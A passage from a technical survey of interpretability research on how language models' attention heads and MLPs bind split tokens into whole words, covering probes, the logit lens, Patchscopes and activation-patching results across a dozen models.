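Later work has supported the first stage more than the boundaries between stages, which Lad and colleagues call fuzzy. Results from Kamoda and colleagues and from Busigin and Pinter fit the first stage. Busigin and Pinter also found that a simple linear measure of the early residual stream can distinguish words the model will assemble successfully from those it won't. None of this requires copying to stop once words are complete, and the strong previous-token heads past the middle of OLMo and OLMoE suggest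 that it continues.

### One head with three jobs

The name "previous-token head" can also be too narrow. One early head in Claude Haiku 3.5 was already known to help measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the one before. Luger and colleagues found two more uses for it in ordinary text. The tokenizer splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" back to "1". It also often attends between the parts of long words, for example from "ability" back to "interpret".

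The three behaviours form separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs, and together they cover most of the examples that Luger and colleagues examined. A researcher who tested the head only on split words would call it a detokenization head, but would name it differently after testing only line breaks. In dates, the head attends strongly for the years 1000 to 1986 but, oddly, not for 1987 to 1999. Luger and colleagues discovered this only by trying one year after another in the same prompt.

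Xu found a similar mixture in Pythia 410M. Head 11.14 mainly attends to the first token, so a system that gives each head one label would not count it as an induction head, even though its induction ratio is 124, more than twice the cutoff. A head's label can also depend on where in the text it is measured. In the GPT-2-style model, seven of nine previous-token heads kept their label at all five positions Xu checked.

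### Images do not follow the same pattern

Local attention in early layers may be more a response to text than a general property of Transformers. *Shallow to Deep* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied image encoders, which process patches of a picture much as a language model processes tokens. The average attention distance was long in the shallowest layers, shorter in the middle and long again in the deep layers. Clear local structure appeared only in the middle, whereas earlier work had assumed that the shallow layers mainly attend to neighbouring patches.

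Attention in the shallow layers was noisy but closely resembled a map of the edges in the image. It also poorly predicted which patches the system could discard. Zhang and colleagues improved average performance by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points by removing no patches in those layers and more in later ones.

Images contain no words split into pieces by a tokenizer, and a patch has neighbours on every side instead of one predecessor, so a head that attends exactly one step back is less useful in an image encoder. A layer's average attention distance can also be long even when some of its heads are very local, because very distant heads raise the average.

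### From attention to function

Attention patterns are most reliable for ruling out copying. A head that gives the previous position almost no attention copies almost nothing from it, unless the value vector there is unusually large. A high attention weight is harder to interpret, because the vector at the attended position may contain information about more than the token there.

Luger and colleagues describe a head that, in a text about a trip to Zambia, attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the unrelated word "a". The attention weight was 0.87, and it dropped to 0.08 when they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia". The head was responding to information that an earlier head had copied from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a". A deep head that attends one step back can likewise be responding to information copied to that position rather than to the token itself.

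Ranking heads by what they write gives different results from ranking them by where they attend. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) compares the two approaches for heads that fetch information from long texts. The two rankings shared only two of their top ten heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma 3 12B. But ranking heads by their effect on the output, like the eigenvalue test for copying, can miss previous-token heads.

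A head that passes the induction test can owe much of its usefulness to other behaviour. In a two-layer model, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that one of the induction heads also makes the model more likely to predict some earlier tokens again, whether or not the text before them matches. They found this by changing the inputs to particular pathways and seeing which predictions got worse. Including this behaviour raised the share of the induction heads' effect on the loss that they could explain from 55 to 73.5 per cent. Tests on repeated random tokens could not have revealed it, because it depends on which tokens tend to recur in real text.

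## When several tokens can be read as one word

To test whether the vector at the last token of a split word comes to represent the whole word, researchers try to recover the word from that vector after each layer. In Llama-2-7b, this works for most split words somewhere between the early and middle layers. The depth depends partly on how they read the vector.

### Three ways to read a vector

A probe is a classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states, the residual-stream vectors after each layer. They train it on some labeled vectors and test it on others. A linear probe multiplies the vector by a trained matrix to get one score per label. Each layer gets its own probe, which can adapt to how that layer represents information. High accuracy shows that the information is present, though the model may not use it. If accuracy is low, the information may still be present, but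 this kind of classifier could not find it with this training data.

The logit lens needs no training. It compares the hidden state $h$ with a vector $u_t$ for every token in the vocabulary and picks the best match:

$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_t \; u_t \cdot h$$

The lens usually takes the $u_t$ from the unembedding matrix, and the result is a prediction of the next token. To find which word a position currently represents, researchers use the input embeddings instead. Either way, the lens works only if the layer represents words in roughly the same directions as the vocabulary vectors. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens fails to give plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that layers may represent the same feature differently.

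For example, suppose the embedding of "cat" is (1, 0), the embedding of "dog" is (0, 1), and a middle layer rotates both by 60 degrees. "Cat" becomes (0.5, 0.87), which scores 0.5 against "cat" and 0.87 against "dog", so the lens wrongly picks "dog". A probe trained at that layer would learn the rotation and identify "cat" correctly.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses the model itself to interpret hidden states. The method copies a hidden state from one text and inserts it in place of a token in a second prompt, such as a request to repeat a word. The model then processes the second prompt as usual. For the last token of "Alexander the Great", the method gives "Great Britain" in an early layer, then "the Great Depression", and finally Alexander. The hidden state is the only information carried over from the first text, but Ghandeharioun and colleagues caution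 that the layers after the insertion can add information that the hidden state did not contain.

### From single neurons to whole words

Kamoda and colleagues trace the term "detokenization" to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who used it for how the first layers of their model processed compound words and words of several tokens. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the observations behind the term. Some neurons in early layers responded to the last tokens of split words, famous names and LaTeX commands, and some in late layers seemed to turn representations back into tokens. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in Pythia models that responded to combinations such as "Bloom" followed by "ington".

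These were individual cases. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues tested thousands of words in *From Tokens to Words*, mainly in Llama-2-7b.

### Recovering the word from its last token

They first tested whether the model distinguishes words from nonwords. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens between words, keeping typical endings at the end. Their probe labelled each last-token vector according to its four nearest neighbours in the training set. Accuracy was close to chance in the first layers, rose between Layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89 per cent at Layer 13. The probe's errors were reasonable, such as taking "Unitarianism" for a nonword and "nonwith" for a word.

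To test whether the probe was only detecting tokens that often occur together, Kaplan and colleagues applied it to the second-to-last token of longer words, where its accuracy reached only 61 per cent. This control has a weakness, because in a three-token word the second-to-last token has one piece before it and the last token has two. But about half of the words had two tokens, so their last token also had only one piece before it. If the nonwords had the same mix of lengths, the probe must have been right on at least 79 per cent of the two-token cases to reach 89 per cent overall, even if it was right on all the others. Whether the word is complete therefore seems to matter, in addition to the number of pieces.

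A vector can indicate that a word is real without identifying which word it is. To test whether it does both, Kaplan and colleagues took words that the tokenizer keeps whole and split them at random, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". Each whole word has its own embedding, so the logit lens can be used to check whether the vector at the last piece matches that word. Accuracy was high from Layer 8, exceeded 80 per cent near Layer 15 and then fell. The lens identified 93 per cent of the words in at least one layer. Typing errors also split words, since the tokenizer has no single token for "develpoment". The lens matched about 40 per cent of misspelled words to the correct spelling at the best layer, and 66 per cent in at least one layer.

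Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding to compare with, so they were tested with Patchscopes. The last token's vector was inserted into the prompt "Repeat this word twice" to see whether the model would write out all the original tokens. With vectors from Layers 5 to 7, it did so for 64 per cent of the words. For 22.6 per cent it failed at every layer, which may mean that the model doesn't represent these words as units, or that it can't spell them from a single vector.

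The successes are ambiguous too. A vector that represents "unhappiness" as a word would let the model repeat it, but a vector that only lists "appiness", preceded by "h", preceded by "un", might do the same. Token binding alone could produce the second kind of vector.

### How the last token collects the word

Kaplan and colleagues measured how much the second token attends to the first in 5,571 two-token words. For comparison, they measured how much single-token words attend to the token before them. In the two-token words, attention to the first token was high in the first two or three layers and then fell by up to about 90 per cent.

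The fall may partly reflect growing attention to the first token of the text, so the comparison with single-token words is more informative. In Layer 0, split words attended to the preceding token slightly less than single-token words did. They attended to it more in Layers 1 and 2, so the extra attention within words began in the network's second layer. From Layer 3 to Layer 17 they attended to it less, and after that the pattern was mixed, with split words attending to it more in six layers. Words of three and four tokens gave similar results.

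They applied the logit lens to each MLP's output to the residual stream. In the experiment with typing errors, the correct word appeared in these outputs a few layers before it appeared in the hidden state. For 70 per cent of the words, it appeared in the MLP output of at least one layer.

They then removed those additions for words split before the ending "ing", "ion" or "est". At each word's last piece, they deleted every MLP output that the lens decoded as the whole word. This affected about 5 per cent of layers, or one or two of the model's 32. The share of words that the lens could recover fell from 85 to 18 per cent, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs made almost no difference.

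Some of this drop follows from the design. The experiment removes vectors because they point towards a word's embedding, and then measures how closely the result points towards that embedding. A second test avoids the problem by measuring answers. Kaplan and colleagues split the names of countries and asked for their capitals:

| Condition | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Country name left whole | 95% |
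| Name split in two | 88% |
| Split, random MLP outputs removed | 74% |
| Split, MLP outputs that decode to the country removed | 41% |

The difference between the last two rows is better evidence that the model uses these additions to identify the country. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that attention first gathers the pieces and the MLPs then retrieve the word from an "inner lexicon" in their weights. Busigin and Pinter dispute this interpretation, based on component-level experiments.

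### Why the depths differ

What looks like the same process appears at quite different depths in the same model. The paper's text and figure captions also differ by a layer or two on some peaks, so the layer numbers below are approximate.

| Test in Llama-2-7b | Words | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Extra attention to the preceding piece | Always split | Layers 1 and 2 |
| Probe separates words from nonwords | Always split | Rises in Layers 2 to 6, best at Layer 13 |
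| Patchscopes repeats the word | Always split | Best at Layers 5 to 7 |
| Logit lens finds the word | Split artificially | High from Layer 8, best near Layer 15 |

One reason is that the tests measure different things. Attention shows when information starts to move, well before the result is complete. The logit lens requires the vector to point towards one particular embedding, so it can miss a word that an early layer represents in other directions. Patchscopes is less strict because a whole network processes the inserted vector and can complete a partly finished representation.

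The words also differ. In training, the model saw "unhappiness" in the same three pieces every time, but it rarely if ever saw "cats" as "ca" and "ts". An unfamiliar split may take more layers to resolve. Applying Patchscopes to the artificially split words would show how much of the gap between Layer 7 and Layer 15 comes from the method.

Models also differ in how early they recover words. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fed three models text split into single characters. They counted a token from the normal tokenization as recovered if it was among the logit lens's five best matches at any position. Gemma-2-9B recovered most tokens in its early layers. Llama-3.2-3B recovered about a quarter early on and most of the rest only in the middle to late layers. Recovery followed a similar pattern across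 layers when the text was randomly split into larger pieces.

The late recoveries seem to matter little. Yang and colleagues removed the part of each character's vector that pointed towards the recovered token, from a chosen layer to the end of the network. In Llama-3.2-3B, starting the removal in the early layers badly reduced accuracy on question-answering tests, even though the lens could find only a quarter of the tokens there, while starting after the late rise had little effect. An early start also changes more layers, which could account for some of the damage, but the result suggests the model has already used many of its words by the time the lens finds most of them. Blocking attention between characters of the same token in only the first five layers also lowered recovery in all three models.

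The amount of recovery is a poor predictor of accuracy loss when comparing different models. On a set of school science questions, single-character input lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, although its best recovery was only 54 per cent, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered 70 per cent and lost 35.8 points. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, however, larger models recovered more in their early layers and lost less accuracy.

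Comparing whole vectors also points to the middle layers. *TokDrift* (2025) rewrote code to change its tokens, then compared the original and rewritten versions' vectors at the last changed token in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The vectors were most similar in the middle layers and diverged again at the output. Like the logit lens, this measure depends on two vectors lining up closely, so it could easily miss an earlier stage at which the model already represents the word.

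### What the last token loses

Feucht and colleagues found that the separate pieces of a word do not remain readable alongside its word-level representation, which suggests that early layers do more than add that representation. They trained linear probes on hidden states of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict the token at the current position, the next one, and each of the three before it. They used one probe for each layer and offset, trained on 428,000 tokens of varied text.

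They tested the probes on factual statements that the models complete correctly, comparing the last token of each subject with all other tokens. At the last token of "Star Wars", for example, the probes' accuracy on both "Star" and "Wars" fell sharply in the early layers. Accuracy declined more slowly at most other tokens. It did not drop this way at single-token subjects, where the probes identified the preceding token almost every time. The last tokens of about 80,000 Wikipedia words split into several tokens followed the same pattern as those of multi-token subjects.

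Feucht and colleagues call this erasure and treat it as a trace of the model forming a unit. They turned it into a score for any sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$. Let $\delta(t,i)$ be the fall, between Layer 1 and Layer 9, in the probability that a probe at position $t$ gives to the correct token at position $t+i$. Then

$$\psi = \frac{1}{1+2n}\Big(\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\;\sum_{i=-2}^{-1} s(t,i)\,\delta(t,i)\Big)$$

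where $s(t,i)$ is $+1$ if position $t+i$ lies inside the sequence and $-1$ if it lies before it. A sequence scores highly if its tokens lose information about each other but keep information about what came before.

Take "go to Calgary", with the city split into "Cal", "g" and "ary", and these invented values for the fall in probability:

| Position | Own token | One back | Two back |
|---|---|---|---|
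| to | not needed | 0 | 0 |
| Cal | not needed | 0.1 | 0 |
| g | not needed | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| ary | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

For "Calgary", the falls inside the word add up to 2.7, and those reaching outside it add up to 0.2. The score is the difference, 2.5, divided by 7, or 0.36. The fragment "gary" scores only 0.12, because both of its tokens lose information about "Cal", which lies outside it. "To Calgary" scores 0.32. An algorithm that picks the highest-scoring sequences first, without overlaps, would therefore choose "Calgary".

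Running this algorithm on 500 Wikipedia articles and keeping sequences that occurred more than once gave a list of about 1,800 items for Llama-2-7b. About 45 per cent were split words or names, such as "Mediterranean" and "North Dakota". The list contained under 2 per cent of the split words in the articles, perhaps partly because it excluded words that occurred only once. For Llama-3-8b, only 5 per cent of about 900 items were split words or names, and others were phrases such as "gold medalists" or fragments such as "an unincorpor". Llama-3-8b's tokenizer has four times as many tokens, so it splits fewer words. Even so, a high score is weak evidence that the model treats a particular sequence as a unit. The average loss at the ends of words and names is much better established than the vocabulary.

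### Gone, or only unreadable?

A failed probe can't establish that the information has left the vector, which is what "erasure" suggests. Kaplan and colleagues' results from the same model suggest that the information is still there. Llama-2-7b could write out all the pieces of most split words from vectors in Layers 5 to 7, at about the depth where the linear probes were losing them.

Both results make sense if the model has replaced a list of pieces with the identity of the word. Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "patrolling" into "pat" and "rolling", but the meaning of "patrolling" is unrelated to "pat". A model that has learned the word's spelling can still produce "pat" from the word's identity. A linear probe would have to learn that connection separately for each word, and many of the words would be rare or absent in 428,000 tokens of training text. The probe would then fail even if the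 vector identified the word perfectly.

Feucht and colleagues checked whether the probes' training data contained too few names. The test names were about as rare in the training text as the other test sequences, and the drop was much smaller at the first and middle tokens of names. These checks rule out a simple imbalance but not a change of format at the last token, because for ordinary tokens the probe can rely on a way of storing the preceding token that is shared across words.

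Shuffled nonwords would be a good test of whether the pieces become unreadable because a word has replaced them. If so, the pieces should stay readable at the end of a nonword, where there is no word to replace them. If they become unreadable there too, the early layers probably discard them whether or not they form a word. Feucht and colleagues studied only known names and mention invented town names as an open case.

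The format matters for induction even if no information is lost. An induction head computes its keys with a fixed matrix, so it reads the predecessor linearly, much as a probe does. In the Dursley example, a head in a deep layer would have difficulty finding "urs" in the vector at "ley" if that vector now represents only the whole name. Literal matching inside split words should therefore be easier in early layers, while deep heads would have to match on whole words or on something looser. This would fit Luger and colleagues' finding that literal matching is more common early in Claude Haiku 3.5. It would also give a reason for shallow copying, but only in split words, since a single-token word's predecessor remains readable.

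### New tokens and other languages

If one vector can represent a whole word, it should be possible to give the model that vector in place of the pieces. Kaplan and colleagues did this to add words to Llama-2-7b's vocabulary. For each new word they took the last-token vector from the earliest layer $\ell$ at which Patchscopes succeeded. They then converted it into an input embedding with a map learned from the existing tokens:

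$$T_\ell = \arg\min_{T^{\top}T = I} \sum_t \lVert T\,h_\ell(t) - e_t \rVert^2$$

Here $h_\ell(t)$ is the vector for token $t$ at that layer and $e_t$ is its embedding. The condition on $T$ allows only rotations and reflections, so the map undoes the kind of drift in the "cat" and "dog" example. A second map produced the output vectors. A short training run refined only the new entries.

On English Wikipedia text, next-token accuracy was 51.9 per cent with the new words and 52.2 per cent without them. Replacing the decoded vectors with averages of the pieces' embeddings reduced it to 47.3 per cent. The gap was much larger in Arabic, where accuracy was 53.2 per cent with the decoded vectors and 21.1 per cent with averages. The expanded vocabularies shortened the input by 10.5 to 14.5 per cent.

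*Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 14 languages, mainly in the model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The need is greater outside the Latin alphabet, and Odia, an Indian language, takes about ten times as many tokens as English for the same content. After the new embeddings were trained further, decoded vectors outperformed the alternatives for most languages in non-Latin scripts, in several cases by about 20 points. Averaging the pieces worked best for languages in the Latin alphabet. Results were poor for languages the model does not officially support, such as Amharic, and Mehta and colleagues attribute this to weaker internal representations.

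More training in a language does not always help a model assemble tokens into whole words. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used the logit lens to compare how early layers assemble words before and after finetuning. Assembly improved in Arabic and German, but Chinese became more fragmented.

Mehta and colleagues also looked for units smaller than a word. The tokenizer splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". Patchscopes could read "Lay" from the vector at "ay" in the first layer, and "Layla" from the vector at "la" in the fifth. They found the same gradual merging in languages from English to Gujarati, and concluded that partial words are steps towards the full one. Reading "Lay" before "Layla" fits that account, but "la" could also collect "L" and "ay" separately, without using the combined "Lay". Changing the vector at "ay" and checking whether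 the model still recovers "Layla" would help distinguish the two.

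## What happens when components are patched or removed

Busigin and Pinter used activation patching to test thousands of English words. This method runs a model on two inputs and replaces one component's output in the second run with that component's output from the first. If the second run's result moves closer to the first's, the component carried information that separates the two inputs, and later layers used it. A probe or a lens can't show that later layers use the information it finds.

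### Scoring a reassembled word

The experiments take words that the tokenizer keeps whole, split them into pieces, such as "poor" into "po" and "or", and run the model on both versions. Canonicity is the cosine similarity between the vector at the last piece and the vector of the whole word, so a score of 1 means the two point in the same direction. In Llama-2-7b, Busigin and Pinter read both vectors after Layer 30, the second-to-last layer, because the final layer reshapes the vector to predict the next token.

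The canonicity score predicts the model's behaviour well. In the highest-scoring fifth of splits, the model's top prediction for the next token was the same as for the whole word 78 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent in the lowest fifth. After "ad|vanced", the model predicts continuations such as "technology", but after "advance|d" it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it processes the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

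Busigin and Pinter then paired splits that work with splits that fail. "po|or" scores 0.91 and "err|or" scores 0.48. Both end in "or", so the difference must come from the first piece, which can affect the last only through attention. "fo|lder" (0.94) and "fo|od" (0.51) share their first piece, so attention has almost the same content to fetch in both runs. The difference there must come from the last piece and how the model combines it with the first.

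For Llama-2-7b they built 6,409 pairs with a shared ending and 6,254 with a shared beginning. They patched one component at a time from the successful split into the failed one and measured

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

where $c$ is the similarity to the successful word. When the patch goes from "po|or" into "err|or", $c$ measures how far the run on "err|or" has moved towards "poor".

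### Attention and the MLP in Layer 1

For pairs with a shared ending, patching the output of Layer 1's attention at the last piece raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69. Successful splits scored 0.91, so the patch closed 53 per cent of the gap, more than patching any other attention or MLP output in the network. Patching components in Layer 0 had no effect. Information about the first piece therefore reaches the last piece mainly in Layer 1, the network's second layer. This agrees with Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, who measured extra attention within split words in Layers 1 and 2 of the same model.

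The patch also changed the model's predictions. The model's top prediction for the failed split matched its top prediction for the successful word 3.5 per cent of the time before the patch and 27.6 per cent afterwards. The rate was 60.4 per cent for successful splits, and 3.9 per cent when the patch came from an unrelated word.

For pairs with a shared beginning, the same attention patch closed 1 per cent of the gap. The attention outputs in the two runs were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.95, so there was little to transfer. Patching the output of Layer 1's MLP closed 53 per cent.

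Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention carries information from the first piece and the MLP combines it with the last. The evidence for the attention step is strong. The MLP result is harder to interpret because the MLP's output for "fo|lder" contains information about "lder" whatever the first piece is. The run on "fo|od" already has "fo", so the patch may only need to supply "lder" for later layers to build "folder". A patch from an unrelated word closed 12 per cent of the gap, but a stricter control would use the MLP output from "shou|lder", which has the same last piece. If that patch moved "fo|od" almost as far towards "folder", the MLP would mostly be passing on the identity of the last piece.

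Setting the output of Layer 1's MLP to zero at the word's last piece lowered the canonicity of successful splits from 0.95 to 0.78, which suggests that the MLP helps represent the word but that part of the representation remains without it. Doing the same in Layer 0 had a similar effect, and doing it after Layer 3 had little effect.

Three of Layer 1's 32 attention heads contribute most to bringing in the first piece. Patching head 27 alone closed 17 per cent of the gap, and heads 24 and 28 together closed another 7 per cent. Patching all three at once closed 39 per cent, well above the 24 per cent expected from adding those effects. Almost all of the effect came from the value vectors at the first piece. Patching the queries, keys or attention patterns changed very little, so the heads attend in much the same way in both runs but move different content.

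The heads' output points only weakly towards the embedding of the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053. That is still well above chance, since a random vector in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream would typically have a similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative. After the attention step, the word's last piece carries a weak signal of the whole word but not a finished representation of it.

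To check whether Layer 1 does the same for any two neighbouring tokens, Busigin and Pinter patched between ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". They measured similarity to the successful run's vector at Layer 30 because these pairs have no single-token version. The attention patch closed 6.2 per cent of the gap for ordinary pairs and 50.8 per cent for split words.

The low figure means that the information Layer 1 moves between words has little influence on the vector near the end of the network. It does not show that Layer 1 ignores neighbouring words, because an induction head in a layer between could still use that information. Pairs that form a fixed phrase, such as "hot dog", would be a useful intermediate case.

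### Does the MLP look words up?

Kaplan and colleagues proposed that MLPs retrieve words from a stored lexicon. Busigin and Pinter dispute this for Layer 1. They multiplied the MLP's output at the last piece by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose from 0.78 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.95 at $\alpha = 1$ and then declined, with no threshold or sudden step. They argue that this rules out a discrete lookup.

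The experiment can't settle the matter, because it scales what comes out of the MLP and leaves its input alone. Suppose the MLP does retrieve a stored vector $m$ in one all-or-nothing step. Let $r$ be the rest of the stream, perpendicular to $m$ and equally long, and let the whole word be $r + m$. Ignoring the later layers, canonicity is then

$$\cos(r + \alpha m,\; r + m) = \frac{1+\alpha}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}$$

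This gives 0.71 at $\alpha = 0$, 0.95 at $\alpha = 0.5$, 1 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.95 at $\alpha = 2$ and 0.86 at $\alpha = 4$. A pure lookup therefore produces the same smooth rise and fall.

A better experiment would change the MLP's input gradually, for example by blending the attention outputs of "err|or" and "po|or" in different proportions. A sudden jump in the MLP's output would favour a discrete lookup. A smooth response would count against one, but it would still allow a softer kind of lexicon. An MLP with one hidden layer computes

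$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_m f(k_m \cdot x)\, v_m$$

so one can always describe it as a memory that compares its input with stored patterns $k_m$ and adds up the matching vectors $v_m$. (Llama's MLPs multiply in an extra gate, which doesn't affect the point.) The real disagreement is then whether a few entries specific to one word do the work or many entries shared between words. Removing individual entries and checking which words suffer would address this more directly.

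### How longer words come together

Words with more pieces take more layers to bind, but each additional piece adds fewer layers. Busigin and Pinter split words into up to six pieces and paired words that differ only in the first piece, such as "ant|ic|ipa|tion" and "part|ic|ipa|tion". They then patched the whole residual stream at the last piece, one layer at a time, and found the first layer where this closed 80 per cent of the gap. It was Layer 2 for two pieces, Layer 5 for three and Layer 6 for six, which is less than a fifth of the way through the 32-layer model.

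Distance within the word matters, as well as the word's length. When three-piece words differed in the middle piece instead of the first, the 80 per cent point came at Layer 3.

A second set of patches tested whether the middle pieces pass information on. In a successful run, Busigin and Pinter replaced the vector at a middle piece with the one from the failed run. The token there is the same in both words, so the two vectors differ only in the information they contain from the first piece. Canonicity at the last piece fell, so the last piece uses information carried by the middle pieces. Each middle piece mattered in only two or three layers, and this window shifted about one layer later with each successive piece.

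Replacing all the middle pieces at once reduced canonicity by up to 9 per cent in three-piece words and 21 per cent in five-piece words. In the five-piece words, this reduction was 1.6 times the sum of the reductions from replacing each piece alone, so the relays are partly redundant. These percentages probably understate how much the model relies on relays, because each patch changed only one layer and a middle piece could collect the same information again in the next layer.

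This supports the view of Mehta and colleagues that partial words such as "Lay" are steps towards "Layla". It also shows that Llama-2-7b doesn't gather all the pieces in a single layer, although a model with enough heads and width could in principle do so. The last piece can still attend directly to the first, and the experiments don't establish how much information moves this way rather than through partial words.

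### Twelve models and three position encodings

Busigin and Pinter repeated the tests on models from eight families and found both steps in all of them. The number of layers needed depended on the position encoding. The table's fourth column gives the share of the gap closed by patching the residual stream after Layer 1, and the last three give the first layer at which the patch closes 80 per cent of the gap.

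| Model | Position encoding | Layers | Closed after Layer 1 | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | RoPE | 28 | 83% | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Pythia 410M | RoPE | 24 | 74% | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | RoPE | 32 | 62% | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Llama-2-7b | RoPE | 32 | 61% | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Pythia 1B | RoPE | 16 | 60% | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | RoPE | 26 | 52% | 2 | 4 | 5 |
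| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 51% | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| OPT 1.3B | Learned | 24 | 26% | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| OPT 6.7B | Learned | 32 | 16% | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned | 24 | 4% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | Learned | 36 | 2% | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 48 | 2% | 7 | 14 | 17 |

In Busigin and Pinter's summary, models with RoPE need 1 to 5 layers and models with learned absolute positions need 5 to 10. BLOOM, the only ALiBi model, falls between the two groups for two-piece words but needs as many layers as GPT-2 XL for four-piece words.

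The groups separate cleanly by layer number but not by relative depth. For two-piece words, GPT-2 XL reaches 80 per cent at Layer 7 of 48, about 15 per cent of the way through the network, while Pythia 1B reaches the same level at Layer 3 of 16, about 19 per cent of the way through. This suggests that word assembly takes a certain number of steps, regardless of the network's total depth.

Differences in tokenizer, training data or model size seem unlikely to explain the split. GPT-J and GPT-Neo use the same tokenizer and training data, yet patching after Layer 1 closes 83 per cent of the gap in GPT-J and only 4 per cent in GPT-Neo. GPT-J is larger, but Pythia 1B is smaller than GPT-Neo and still reaches 60 per cent. However, the comparison is limited because three of the six RoPE models belong to one family, and no two models differ only in their position encoding. Busigin and Pinter also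 had to accept much smaller differences in canonicity when building pairs for some models, down to 0.05 for GPT-Neo compared with 0.30 for Llama-2-7b.

The proposed explanation is that relative encodings let a head find the previous token straight away. This fits all twelve models, but nobody has tested it. The obvious test would be to train two models that differ only in their encodings.

Patching the vector of a word's first piece, instead of its last, shows when the model stops reading from it. This patch loses most of its effect by about Layer 2 in the RoPE models but remains effective through Layers 5 to 8 in the models with learned positions. This is some of the best evidence that binding within a word ends early, since attention patterns alone can't show that later reading makes no difference.

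The weights of head 0.7 in GPT-2 small favor tokens that would complete a word. In larger GPT-2 models, however, almost none of the word-level information has arrived by the end of Layer 1. If GPT-2 small behaves the same way, the head's preference contributes little by itself.

All these results concern English words that also exist as single tokens, because measuring canonicity requires a whole-word vector for comparison. That excludes most rare words, technical terms and names, for which assembly probably matters most. The model has seen such words split the same way throughout training and may handle them differently from a forced split like "err|or". The patching experiments also presented each word alone, after a start-of-text token, though some evidence carries over to running text. In sentences from Wikipedia, a linear measure at Layer 2 ranked a successful split above a failed one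 97 per cent of the time. A model might also represent a word correctly but in different directions from those of its single token, and the split would then score as a partial failure on canonicity.

### Previous-token heads in a GPT-2 circuit

Copying from the preceding token also matters when no word is split. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Previous-token heads copy "John" into the position of "went". When "John" occurs again, induction heads match it to that copy and attend to "went". In this circuit, their output mainly signals to later heads that John has already appeared, and where. Those heads steer attention away from John, so the model copies "Mary".

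To find the copying heads, Wang and colleagues used path patching, which changes a head's output only along its route to a chosen destination. They replaced a head's output with its output on sentences with three unrelated names, but only along the route to the induction heads' keys at "went". Patching heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the clearest effect. They also had the highest previous-token scores on random tokens, so their behaviour isn't specific to sentences about names.

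The same test on the induction heads' queries showed no significant effect. This is evidence against pointer arithmetic, which would work through the queries. The induction heads appear to rely on token binding, at least in this task.

Wang and colleagues measured the circuit's performance by the logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". They replaced everything outside the circuit with average values and then removed copying heads in the same way.

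| Copying heads removed from the circuit | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 3.10 |
| 2.2 | 2.28 |
| 4.11 | 1.75 |
| Both | 1.31 |

A logit difference of 3.10 makes "Mary" about 22 times as likely as "John", while a difference of 1.31 makes it nearly four times as likely. Without either head, the circuit still makes the right name more likely, partly because separate duplicate-token heads can detect the repeated name without any binding.

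The two heads are in Layers 2 and 4 of 12, which is consistent with word assembly starting late in other models with learned positions. Removing the Layer 0 MLP by itself makes the model prefer "John".

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the circuit depends on this exact form of sentence. They added one or two sentences about Mary, so that both names were repeated. The circuits they found for the new prompts reused every head from the original circuit, including the previous-token heads, and shared 85 to 92 per cent of their connections with it.

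They also found that testing a circuit in isolation can make it look better than the full model. With two sentences added to the prompt, the original circuit's logit difference was 3.17, while the full model's was only 1.23, because removing everything else had cut off the misleading information about Mary. The losses in the table above were measured in the isolated circuit, so removing the same heads from the full model could do more or less damage.

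Redundancy makes removal experiments even harder to interpret. When Wang and colleagues removed the three heads that copy "Mary" to the output, other heads compensated, so the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports a similar pattern for induction, measured by how much better a model predicts a block of random tokens the second time it appears. Five heads identified as induction heads by their behaviour accounted for 60.8 per cent of that improvement. The rest depended on related heads, but removing any one of these had almost no effect.

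### Which layers need the earlier text

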